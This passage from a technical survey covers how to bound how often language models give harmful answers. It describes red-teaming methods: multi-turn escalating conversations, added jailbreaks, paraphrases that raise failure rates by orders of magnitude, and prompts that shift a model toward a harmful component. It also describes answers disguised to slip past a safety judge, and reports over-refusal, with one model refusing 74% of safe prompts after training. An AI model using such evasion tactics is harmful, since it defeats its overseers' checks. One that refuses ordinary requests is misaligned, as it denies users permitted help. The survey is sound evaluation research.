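|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000,000 | 693 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 | about 693,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 | about 693 million |

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The model with the fewest failures, Olmo-3-7B, gave no harmful answer to about 257 of the requests. For any one of these, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the limits for all 313 requests are correct together can divide the 5% chance of error by 313, which raises the limit for a request with no failures to 8.7 in 10,000.

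The whole experiment produced more than three million answers per model. If all of a model's answers had been safe, its average failure probability would be at most about one in a million, but only for those 313 requests. For new requests from the same source, the limit would be about 1% ($3/313$), because the sample contains only 313 independent prompts. Nearly one request in 100 could fail every time, and the test would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The tester would need more prompts to lower that limit, because extra answers to the same prompts would not change it.

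### From a limit to a deployed service

People send language models billions of requests a day, so even a very low failure probability can produce failures. If each of $N$ independent requests has failure probability $p$, the average number of failures is $Np$ and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a failure probability of one in a billion, a billion requests produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. For a 95% chance of no failures in those billion requests, $p$ would have to be about 5 in 100 billion. To establish that limit, a developer would need about 58 billion trials without a failure, 58 times as many as the requests in the deployment.

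The test and the deployment also have to count the same kind of request. If a tester uses only harmful requests, the limit applies per harmful request. In the earlier example of a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a billion requests include 100,000 harmful ones. A limit of one in a million allows 0.1 failures on average among those, instead of the 1,000 it would allow if it applied to all billion requests.

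The same formula gives the chance that a user succeeds at least once in $k$ independent tries. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the user has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. Someone who can automate the requests may find it easy to make that many.

This calculation requires the failure probability of the particular prompt that the user repeats. The invented chatbot with nine weak spots fails on 0.099% of requests on average, but on most requests it fails only once in 10,000 tries. If a user picks one of its 10,000 requests at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance of a harmful answer is about 10%. For the model that fails equally often on every request, the chance is 63%, the highest possible for that average. A limit on the average failure rate therefore also limits the risk from repeating a randomly chosen prompt, but not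 the risk from a user who tries new wordings until one works.

### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing in a 10-hour mission. A single copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

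Programmers normally fix each bug they find, and "reliability growth" models use the trend in failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

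Developers of language models follow a similar cycle. They look for prompts that produce harmful answers, train the model on those prompts and test it again. Failures may become rarer with each round, but the developer still needs either a very large new test or an assumption that the trend will continue.

Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs and assuming they fail independently. At such low probabilities, nobody can run enough experiments to show that the failures are independent. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model and a filter has the same problem.

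In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art. They wrote that developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that software in the most critical roles meets its numerical requirements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

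Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input per hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls from 1.14 million years to about 32 years. With one input per month, it falls to 16 days. They didn't think this helped with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second.

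A chatbot may fit the exception better if the target is set per user-hour rather than per hour of the whole service. In the earlier example, each user sends a harmful request about once every 500 hours, so a target of one harmful answer per billion user-hours allows a failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per harmful request. About six million trials without a failure would establish this. If each trial takes 10 seconds, including the judging, 1,000 copies of the model could finish in about 17 hours. If the target were one harmful answer per billion hours of the whole service, the same 1,000 copies would need about 3,800 years.

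To test for the user-hour target, the tester would need six million independently drawn harmful requests that resemble what users will send, and a judge that almost never misses a harmful answer. These requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### When the test finds failures

The zero-failure limit is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to repeated answers to one prompt. For a system with failure probability $p$, the number of failures $X$ in $n$ independent trials follows the binomial distribution:

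$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a tester observes $x$ failures, the lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $X \ge x$ has probability $\alpha/2$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $X \le x$ has probability $\alpha/2$. The resulting interval has a confidence level of at least $1-\alpha$ and doesn't assume a normal distribution. For example, ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

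With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$ at 95% confidence. This upper limit is higher than $3/n$ because the interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. A developer who needs only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that end and use $3/n$.

To establish a one-sided limit of one in a million on the failure probability, the tester needs about 3.0 million trials with no failures or 4.7 million with one. They also have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan for 3.0 million and extend the test to 4.7 million only if they see one failure, a model with a failure probability of exactly one in a million would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

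Nazeri and colleagues are more concerned with the lower limit. In one of their examples, they sampled at temperature 0.7 and found no harmful answers, so the lower limit stayed at zero however many answers they drew. At temperature 1.0 they found four, and the interval jumped as the harmful answers appeared. When harmful answers are very rare, sampling may never produce the one needed to show that their probability isn't zero.

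### Adding up harmful branches

Their alternative is to search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their exact probabilities. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty answer.
2. It picks the unfinished answer with the highest score. The score combines the answer's probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful answers.
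3. It computes the most likely next tokens, usually the top 10 or 20, and the judge labels each extended answer.
4. If an extended answer is already harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and goes no further along that branch. Otherwise it keeps the answer for later.
5. When half the computing budget is gone, the search spends the rest on following promising answers, always taking the most likely next token.

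The total is a valid lower bound on the harm probability because the branches don't overlap, and any harmful branches the search misses can only add to the true value. The bound stays valid even if the score is badly wrong, though a bad score wastes the budget on harmless branches.

The proof requires that an answer labelled harmful stays harmful whatever text follows. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a judge that relabels an answer as harmless when later text retracts it does not. The program must also count each branch only once. The last stage of the algorithm, as printed, doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a correct implementation has to add that step.

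Nazeri and colleagues tested the search on Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, with one prompt and a budget of 1,000 tokens. In most settings, plain sampling gave an interval from 0 to 0.264, which corresponds to 12 answers without a failure. With the same budget, the search found lower bounds between $3.6 \times 10^{-34}$ at temperature 0.4 and $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ at temperature 1.0. At temperature 0.2, it found no harmful branch, so its lower bound was zero.

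A positive lower bound shows that the prompt can produce a harmful answer. Any prompt can do so under plain softmax sampling, but these tests kept only the top 10 or 20 tokens at each step, which might have removed every harmful answer. The search showed that some remained at temperature 0.4 and above.

The true probability could be much higher than the lower bound of $3.6 \times 10^{-34}$. At that probability, a service that received this prompt a billion times a day would give a harmful answer less than once every $10^{21}$ years on average. But the two methods together only place the probability between the lower bound and 0.264, a range of almost 33 orders of magnitude. The lower bound may be tiny because harmful answers are that rare, or because the search used up its token budget before finding the likely ones. A larger budget can raise the bound but not lower it.

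### An exact upper bound

To prove an exact upper bound on the failure probability, a search would have to add up the probabilities of safe answers. If the complete answers the judge has labelled safe have total probability $S$, the failure probability is at most $1-S$. Nazeri and colleagues don't attempt this, and all their upper limits come from sampling.

The probabilities of safe answers are harder to add up than those of harmful ones. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, the whole branch counts as harmful, but an answer that begins safely may turn harmful later, so the search has to follow every safe branch to its end. To establish a bound of one in a million, it also has to find safe answers whose probabilities add up to at least 0.999999. If a model has two equally likely choices at each of 40 points in an answer, there are about a trillion equally likely answers, and the judge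 would have to label almost all of them.

Short, fixed refusals are an exception. If a model gives a particular refusal to a prompt with probability 0.9999, it can fail on that prompt with probability at most 0.0001. A developer could train a model to refuse in a standard form, and sampling at a low temperature would make that refusal even more likely. But the developer would have to repeat the proof for every prompt, and the model would have to be this predictable on all of them.

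### Importance sampling

Researchers have also developed methods that estimate the probability of rare failures without proving a bound on it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on very small models with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from simple distributions in which every token is independent, and estimated how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would probably not produce the rare token even once.

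The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating from it. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the failure. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy.

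Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. They then draw $k$ answers from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure probability as

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

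where $p$ is the original model, $q$ is the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose that the original gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 100. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, it appears about five times, and each appearance counts as $10^{-4}$ of a failure. The estimate is $5 \times 10^{-4}/500$, or one in a million.

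If the unsafe version differs from the original more than necessary, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

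The formula's estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be much too low. The unsafe version might rarely give a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often, such as one disguised as a refusal. A few hundred samples would then probably include no answers of that kind, and the estimate would leave them out.

The method would give a guarantee if a developer could prove that every harmful answer is at least, say, 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The original's failure probability would then be at most a ten-thousandth of the unsafe version's. But proving that ratio for every harmful answer brings back the problem of searching the whole tree.

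These estimates do show that we can infer little about similar prompts from a limit on one prompt's failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst of the 25 rewrites.

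### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to draw out an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each test prompt, then use the ten highest values to estimate how the maximum, $p$, grows with the number of prompts, assuming that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

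Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of about one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 about one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its previous value. Applying the same ratio at each further step gives a forecast of 6.1 for the worst in 10,000, or a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, or 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that ask for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to nearly three orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), which suggests that some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated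 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller test sampled answers and counted any that contained a key word. Its forecasts of whether the worst probability would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

Such a forecast can show a developer that trouble is likely, but it can't rule trouble out. For the invented chatbot with nine weak spots, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 41% chance of missing all nine. Every measured probability would then be 0.0001, so the forecast would stay at 0.0001, even though the true worst value is 0.99. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which leaves out attackers who adapt to the model.

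Angell and colleagues combine their estimates with a similar forecast. They used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so most original requests probably had rewrites in both groups. Predicting the worst case for new requests is probably harder.

### Whole conversations

A user can also lead up to a harmful request over several messages. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents QRLLM, a method for certifying how often such conversations produce a harmful answer. QRLLM treats each conversation as one trial, which fails if any answer reveals the target information. The messages within a conversation depend on each other, but the conversations are independent, so the Clopper–Pearson interval still applies.

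The tests cover 68 harmful targets, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each target, Wang and colleagues had language models write related but less openly harmful questions, and kept 100 of them. They connected questions with similar meanings to form a network. They then defined four ways to draw a conversation at random:

- pick questions at random from the whole set, sometimes with a known jailbreak added;
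- follow connections through the network;
- follow connections to a final question that closely resembles the target;
- move towards the target when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

GPT-4o judged 50 sampled conversations for each target and each way of drawing conversations. The table shows the median 95% intervals for the adaptive conversations, in which later messages respond to the target's refusals.

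| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

The highest median interval was 72.1–93.5%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and added jailbreaks. Models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it when it appeared among other questions, even unrelated ones. In 95 of 160 tests of Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions. Developers therefore can't assume that a limit they establish with single messages will hold for conversations.

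Each certificate covers only its own distribution of conversations, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble an attacker's strategies. Nobody knows how often real users have conversations like these. The sample size also limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. With 50 conversations and no failures, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. Lowering the upper end to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure, for each target and each way of sampling conversations.

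## How errors in defining and judging harm change a bound

Every bound on failures so far is based on the answers that a harm judge labels harmful. If the judge misses some harmful answers, the true failure probability can be higher than the bound. A developer who knows what share the judge catches can correct for this by dividing the bound by that share. But a judge can also have a blind spot that nobody has found. People can guard against that by reading a random sample of answers, though they read too slowly to cover enough answers for a very low bound.

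### Why harm has no complete definition

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about wording, such as a ban on listed terms, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. A program can check a rule about wording exactly, but a text can obey the rule and still carry the forbidden meaning. Rules about meaning are closer to what people care about, but no program can apply them correctly in every case. If an answer contains computer code, for example, a program judging it has to work out what the code does, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

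Whether ordinary text is harmful depends on things outside the text, such as the intentions that separate the nurse from the poisoner in the earlier example. Much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves harmless and harmful purposes equally well. The right answer also depends on where the developer deploys the model. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. The two may need different limits on political persuasion, though both should answer factual questions about an election. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, covers elections only when an answer gives false information about how they work, so a certificate that relies on its labels would leave out political manipulation.

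Public benchmarks apply the label "unsafe" to different things. Among the four that Lamb and colleagues use, BeaverTails labels the answer and OpenAI's moderation set labels the user's prompt. Aegis 2.0 labels a conversation unsafe if either the prompt or the answer is unsafe, so a harmful request followed by a perfect refusal counts as "unsafe".

A detailed written policy helps, but it leaves borderline cases. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke a company's safety policy into 269 specific risks, wrote 538 Chinese prompts about them, and altered these to make 8,877 adversarial prompts. Four models gave 37,660 answers in total. Under the policy, a faithful translation of harmful content is itself harmful unless the answer clearly presents it for a purpose such as criticism or risk analysis. When labellers could not apply that rule consistently, the answer got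 a third label, "disputed".

Disputed answers can be common in hard samples. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and, after settling their disagreements, classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated judges disagreed, so the share of such answers in ordinary use is probably much lower. A developer can still prove a bound that holds however those answers are judged by counting every disputed answer as harmful, though a model trained to that standard will refuse more.

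### Word lists, classifiers and human reviewers

A word list gives the same result every time, but it misses paraphrases. It also flags some harmless responses, such as a refusal that names a forbidden chemical.

A trained classifier, or a general language model instructed to act as a judge, considers the whole answer. Error rates for these judges vary widely. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that accept audio, people relabelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 harmful answers (1.6%) and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because of their topic. On the 132 clear answers in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. Yang and colleagues compared seven automated judges on the adversarial prompts, and none had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms.

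Researchers usually assess the other two kinds of judge against labels from human reviewers. Reviewers can recognise harm that nobody put on a list, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Egida, another benchmark that Lamb and colleagues use, takes a majority vote of five people.

### Correcting for a known share of misses

Let $f$ be the true failure probability and $m$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses. The probability $d$ of a harmful answer that the judge detects is

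$$d = (1-m)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{d}{1-m}$$

If a test shows that $d$ is at most $U$, then $f$ is at most $U/(1-m)$. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 on detected harm and a judge that misses 30%, the limit on all harm is

$$\frac{0.0001}{1-0.3} \approx 0.000143$$

or about 1.4 in 10,000. To bring the corrected limit back down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 42,800 trials without a detected failure instead of 30,000.

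A real judge also flags some safe answers. If it does so at rate $a$, it flags a share $d = (1-m)f + a(1-f)$ of all answers, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{d-a}{1-m-a}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language model judges. The estimator is exact if the tester knows $d$, $m$ and $a$, but in practice the tester has to estimate all three. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the standard error grows in proportion to $1/(1-m-a)$, so if a judge misses half of the harmful answers and flags 40% of the safe ones, the standard error is ten times as large as it would be with a perfect judge.

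Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relation into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small set of answers, which the tester uses to estimate the judge's two error rates. The judge then labels a much larger set. To certify a failure rate below $\alpha$, the share that the judge flags has to be below

$$a + (1-m-a)\,\alpha$$

by a margin that allows for sampling error in both sets. One of their illustrations uses $\alpha = 25\%$ with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

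Failure rates for refusals are much lower, which creates two problems. First, if one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones, so the tester can't estimate $m$ from it. Finding 100 harmful answers would take about a million human labels. Second, false alarms hide the failures. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, the judge flags 13.7% of a perfectly safe model's answers, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 raises that by less than 0.01 percentage points. The tester can't detect so small an increase, because the 314 safe answers determine the false-alarm rate only to within a few percentage points.

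Having people recheck the flagged answers solves the second problem. Only confirmed harm then counts, so $a$ is zero and the simple division applies. Three misses in 186 give a 95% upper limit of about 4% on $m$. To establish a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the judge would have to label about 31,000 answers, and people would have to reread about 4,300 flagged ones and find none harmful. This bound depends on two 95% limits, so its overall confidence level is at least 90%. People would have much less to read than all 31,000 answers, and the bound holds provided that the judge misses no larger a share of the new model's harmful answers than it missed in the sample of 186.

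### Unknown blind spots

That condition is the weak point, because $m$ is an average over the harmful answers the tester chose, and judges miss some kinds more than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Yang and colleagues found that two of their 21 ways of altering a prompt made all seven judges detect less harm, so a vote among those judges might not fix the problem.

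Training can make the judge's blind spot matter more. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to harmful requests are harmful, and that one in 100 of those harmful answers is disguised in a way the judge never recognises. The judge also misses 2% of the undisguised harmful answers, so $m$ is about 3%. The developer then trains the model against this judge until undisguised harmful answers are 1,000 times rarer. The disguised ones stay as common as before, like the answers that fooled the reward model in the earlier example.

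The judge now detects harm in about 1 answer in 100,000, and dividing by 0.97 hardly changes that rate. But it misses the disguised harmful answers, which make up another 10 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is about 11 times the corrected rate. The share of harmful answers that the judge misses, $m$, has risen from 3% to 91%. A developer could measure $m$ again after training, but only by finding harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect.

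If the developer knows nothing about $m$, it could be 100%, and the division gives no limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about agents that carry out transactions for customers, where the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A judge's reported failure rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

A human audit avoids the assumption about $m$. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no harm, the zero-failure bound limits total harm to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, whatever the automated judge would have missed. That is 30 times higher than a limit of 1 in 10,000. In the example, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 answers would be harmful, so the reviewers would probably not discover the blind spot.

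At two minutes per answer, the audit takes about 33 hours, and one large enough to lower the limit to one in a million would take about 100,000 hours. Reviewers could focus on answers that seem suspicious, but they would need some idea of where the blind spot is. An automated judge with an assumed miss rate can therefore support a much lower limit than human review alone, but that limit is valid only if the true miss rate is no higher than assumed.

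### PAC-Bayes bounds for judges

A developer might try to replace the assumption with a proved bound on the judge's errors. Lamb and colleagues derive such bounds by applying PAC-Bayes to the judge instead of the model it monitors. They start from five safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion weights (two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard). They adapt each classifier to a benchmark's definition of harm and compress the update to its weights to tighten the bound.

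Their best method, LoRA-GT, can train as little as one number per layer and rounds all the numbers with a single scale factor. For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, the smallest version takes up 80 bits, including the scale factor. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, produced updates of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and every bound was vacuous even with about 300,000 examples.

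The table shows the results for LoRA-GT, with the range across the five judges. An error is any disagreement with the benchmark's label.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Error rate on separate test data | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
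| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

These bounds are informative, especially for Egida, where fewer than 800 examples were available. On BeaverTails the bounds are close to the measured error rates, so more data would barely lower them, and lowering them further would require better judges. An ordinary held-out test gave tighter bounds once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the examples on the two smallest benchmarks, or 1% on Aegis.

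The bounds are computed as if the labels were correct. Lamb and colleagues define the correct label as a fixed function of the prompt and answer, and take that function's values from the benchmark's labels. The certificate therefore bounds how often the judge disagrees with the labellers. If the labellers and the judge both miss the same kind of harm, their agreement counts as success.

The certificate also limits the judge's total error, not $m$, the share of harmful answers that the judge misses. If half of the answers in a test are harmful, a total error of at most 16.9% means that $m$ is at most 33.8%, and the correction multiplies a bound by at most about 1.5. If only one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that labels everything safe has an error rate of 0.01% but misses every harmful answer. To get a useful limit on $m$, the developer would need a separate bound on the judge's error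 on harmful answers.

Even that bound would apply only to answers from the source the developer tested. The BeaverTails answers come from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, so a developer who monitors a different model needs a new labelled sample.

### Harm spread over several answers

Even if the judge is perfect and every answer is acceptable on its own, a person may still be able to combine several answers into something harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this defeats any method that judges each answer separately, whether by its wording or its meaning. Similarly, the average of two people's salaries doesn't reveal either one, but anyone who also learns one salary can work out the other.

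Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, make the argument precise by measuring what a person learns. Let $p(a)$ be the person's belief in a harmful answer $a$ before they use the system, and $p(a \mid h)$ their belief after a series of exchanges $h$. The leakage is

$$\sum_{a} p(a \mid h)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}$$

where the sum covers only the answers that the person should not learn. If someone's belief in the one harmful answer rises from 25% to 83%, the leakage is about 1 nat. Information that the person already had adds nothing, so the measure captures only what the system contributes.

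If every single answer leaks at most $\epsilon$ on average, Glukhov and colleagues prove that $k$ answers together leak at most

$$k\epsilon + \text{a term for how the answers depend on each other}$$

The second term is zero when, for example, the system's answers are independent given the person's initial beliefs. Even then, 100 answers that leak 0.01 nats each can leak 1 nat in total. When the answers reveal more in combination, like the salary figures, the second term can be large even though each answer alone leaks almost nothing.

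They also describe a defence that keeps leakage within a chosen limit. The system gives its real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise an empty one, where $t$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the largest average leakage that any single answer could cause, capped at 1. If the largest leakage is 1 nat and the developer wants to limit 100 answers to 0.1 nats in total, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 even when the dependence term is zero, so the system can answer only one request in 1,000. Harmless users lose 99.9% of the benefit wherever the developer applies the defence. The defence also requires knowing the largest possible leakage over all prompts and all initial beliefs, which nobody can calculate for a general chatbot.

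A guarantee for single answers still covers harms that a single answer can cause, such as a threatening message or a complete set of dangerous instructions. It also reduces the help available to someone who lacks the knowledge to find and combine the pieces. But it doesn't limit what a determined person can learn from the system as a whole. A guarantee for whole conversations, like the certificates from QRLLM, covers more, but a person can get around it by starting a new conversation or using a different company's model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do over time.

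### The cost of a wide definition

A developer worried about borderline answers, blind spots and combinations can widen the definition of harm until it covers nearly everything suspicious. The extreme case is a system that refuses everything, and a model can get much closer to that extreme while its safety scores improve.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests about political persuasion. They used Llama Guard 3 to count unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks and measured over-refusal on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous.

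| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers on the three general benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusals of safe prompts in XSTest | 2% | 74% |

Judged by the first two rows alone, the training worked extremely well. To see how the third row could matter in use, take the earlier service with 40 million requests an hour, 4,000 of them harmful, and suppose that another 400,000 are harmless but look dangerous. If the benchmark rates carried over, training would cut harmful answers from about 1,050 an hour to about 6, but raise wrongful refusals from 8,000 an hour to 296,000. That is roughly 280 extra wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This trade-off may be acceptable for requests about a deadly pathogen, but it isn't for most requests.

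Better data can improve the trade-off between wrongful and correct refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of similar prompts to the training data, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse therefore rose by about half, from 8.12% to 12.28%. The researchers also cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, with a reported 1.2% over-refusal rate on XSTest and an average of 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks.

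A limit on wrongful refusals is much easier to establish than one on harmful answers, because a developer might accept a wrongful refusal rate of 1%. About 300 suitable prompts without a wrongful refusal would show this at 95% confidence. The developer still has to decide which requests the system should answer, and disputed cases make a list of those requests as hard to complete as a list of harmful ones.

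## Theorems that limit what alignment can guarantee

Even with a perfect harm judge and unlimited test data, a developer might be unable to guarantee refusal. Several researchers have proved theorems about this limit, but they are narrower than some of the papers' titles suggest. Most show that no method works for every possible model or program. The two about a single trained model assume that training leaves some harmful behavior that a prompt could elicit.

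### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced Behavior Expectation Bounds, a framework for working out how far a prompt can undo a model's alignment. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$. The probability of any text $s$ is

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

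where $\alpha$ is the weight of the harmful component. It is as if the program secretly picked one of two writers before the first word, choosing the harmful one with probability $\alpha$, and that writer then produced the whole text.

A prompt works as evidence about which writer is at work. If the harmful writer would be more likely to produce the prompt, then the next sentence is more likely to come from that writer too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the harmful component after a prompt $s$ are

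$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose that each sentence of the prompt is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under the harmful component as under the well-behaved one. After $n$ sentences the odds are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{n\beta}$$

They reach 1 to 1 when $n = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, that is about $13.8/\beta$ sentences.

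| $\beta$ | How much likelier each sentence is under the harmful component | Sentences for even odds, $\alpha$ = 1 in a million | Sentences for even odds, $\alpha$ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 139 | 208 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 14 | 21 |
| 5 | 148 times | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 485 million times | 1 | 2 |

If training makes the harmful component 1,000 times rarer, an attacker can cancel the improvement by adding $6.9/\beta$ sentences to the prompt, because the odds of the harmful component grow exponentially with the prompt's length. At $\beta = 1$, that is about seven sentences.

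### The formal conditions

The main theorem has four conditions:

- Every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).
- The model is a mixture in which $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
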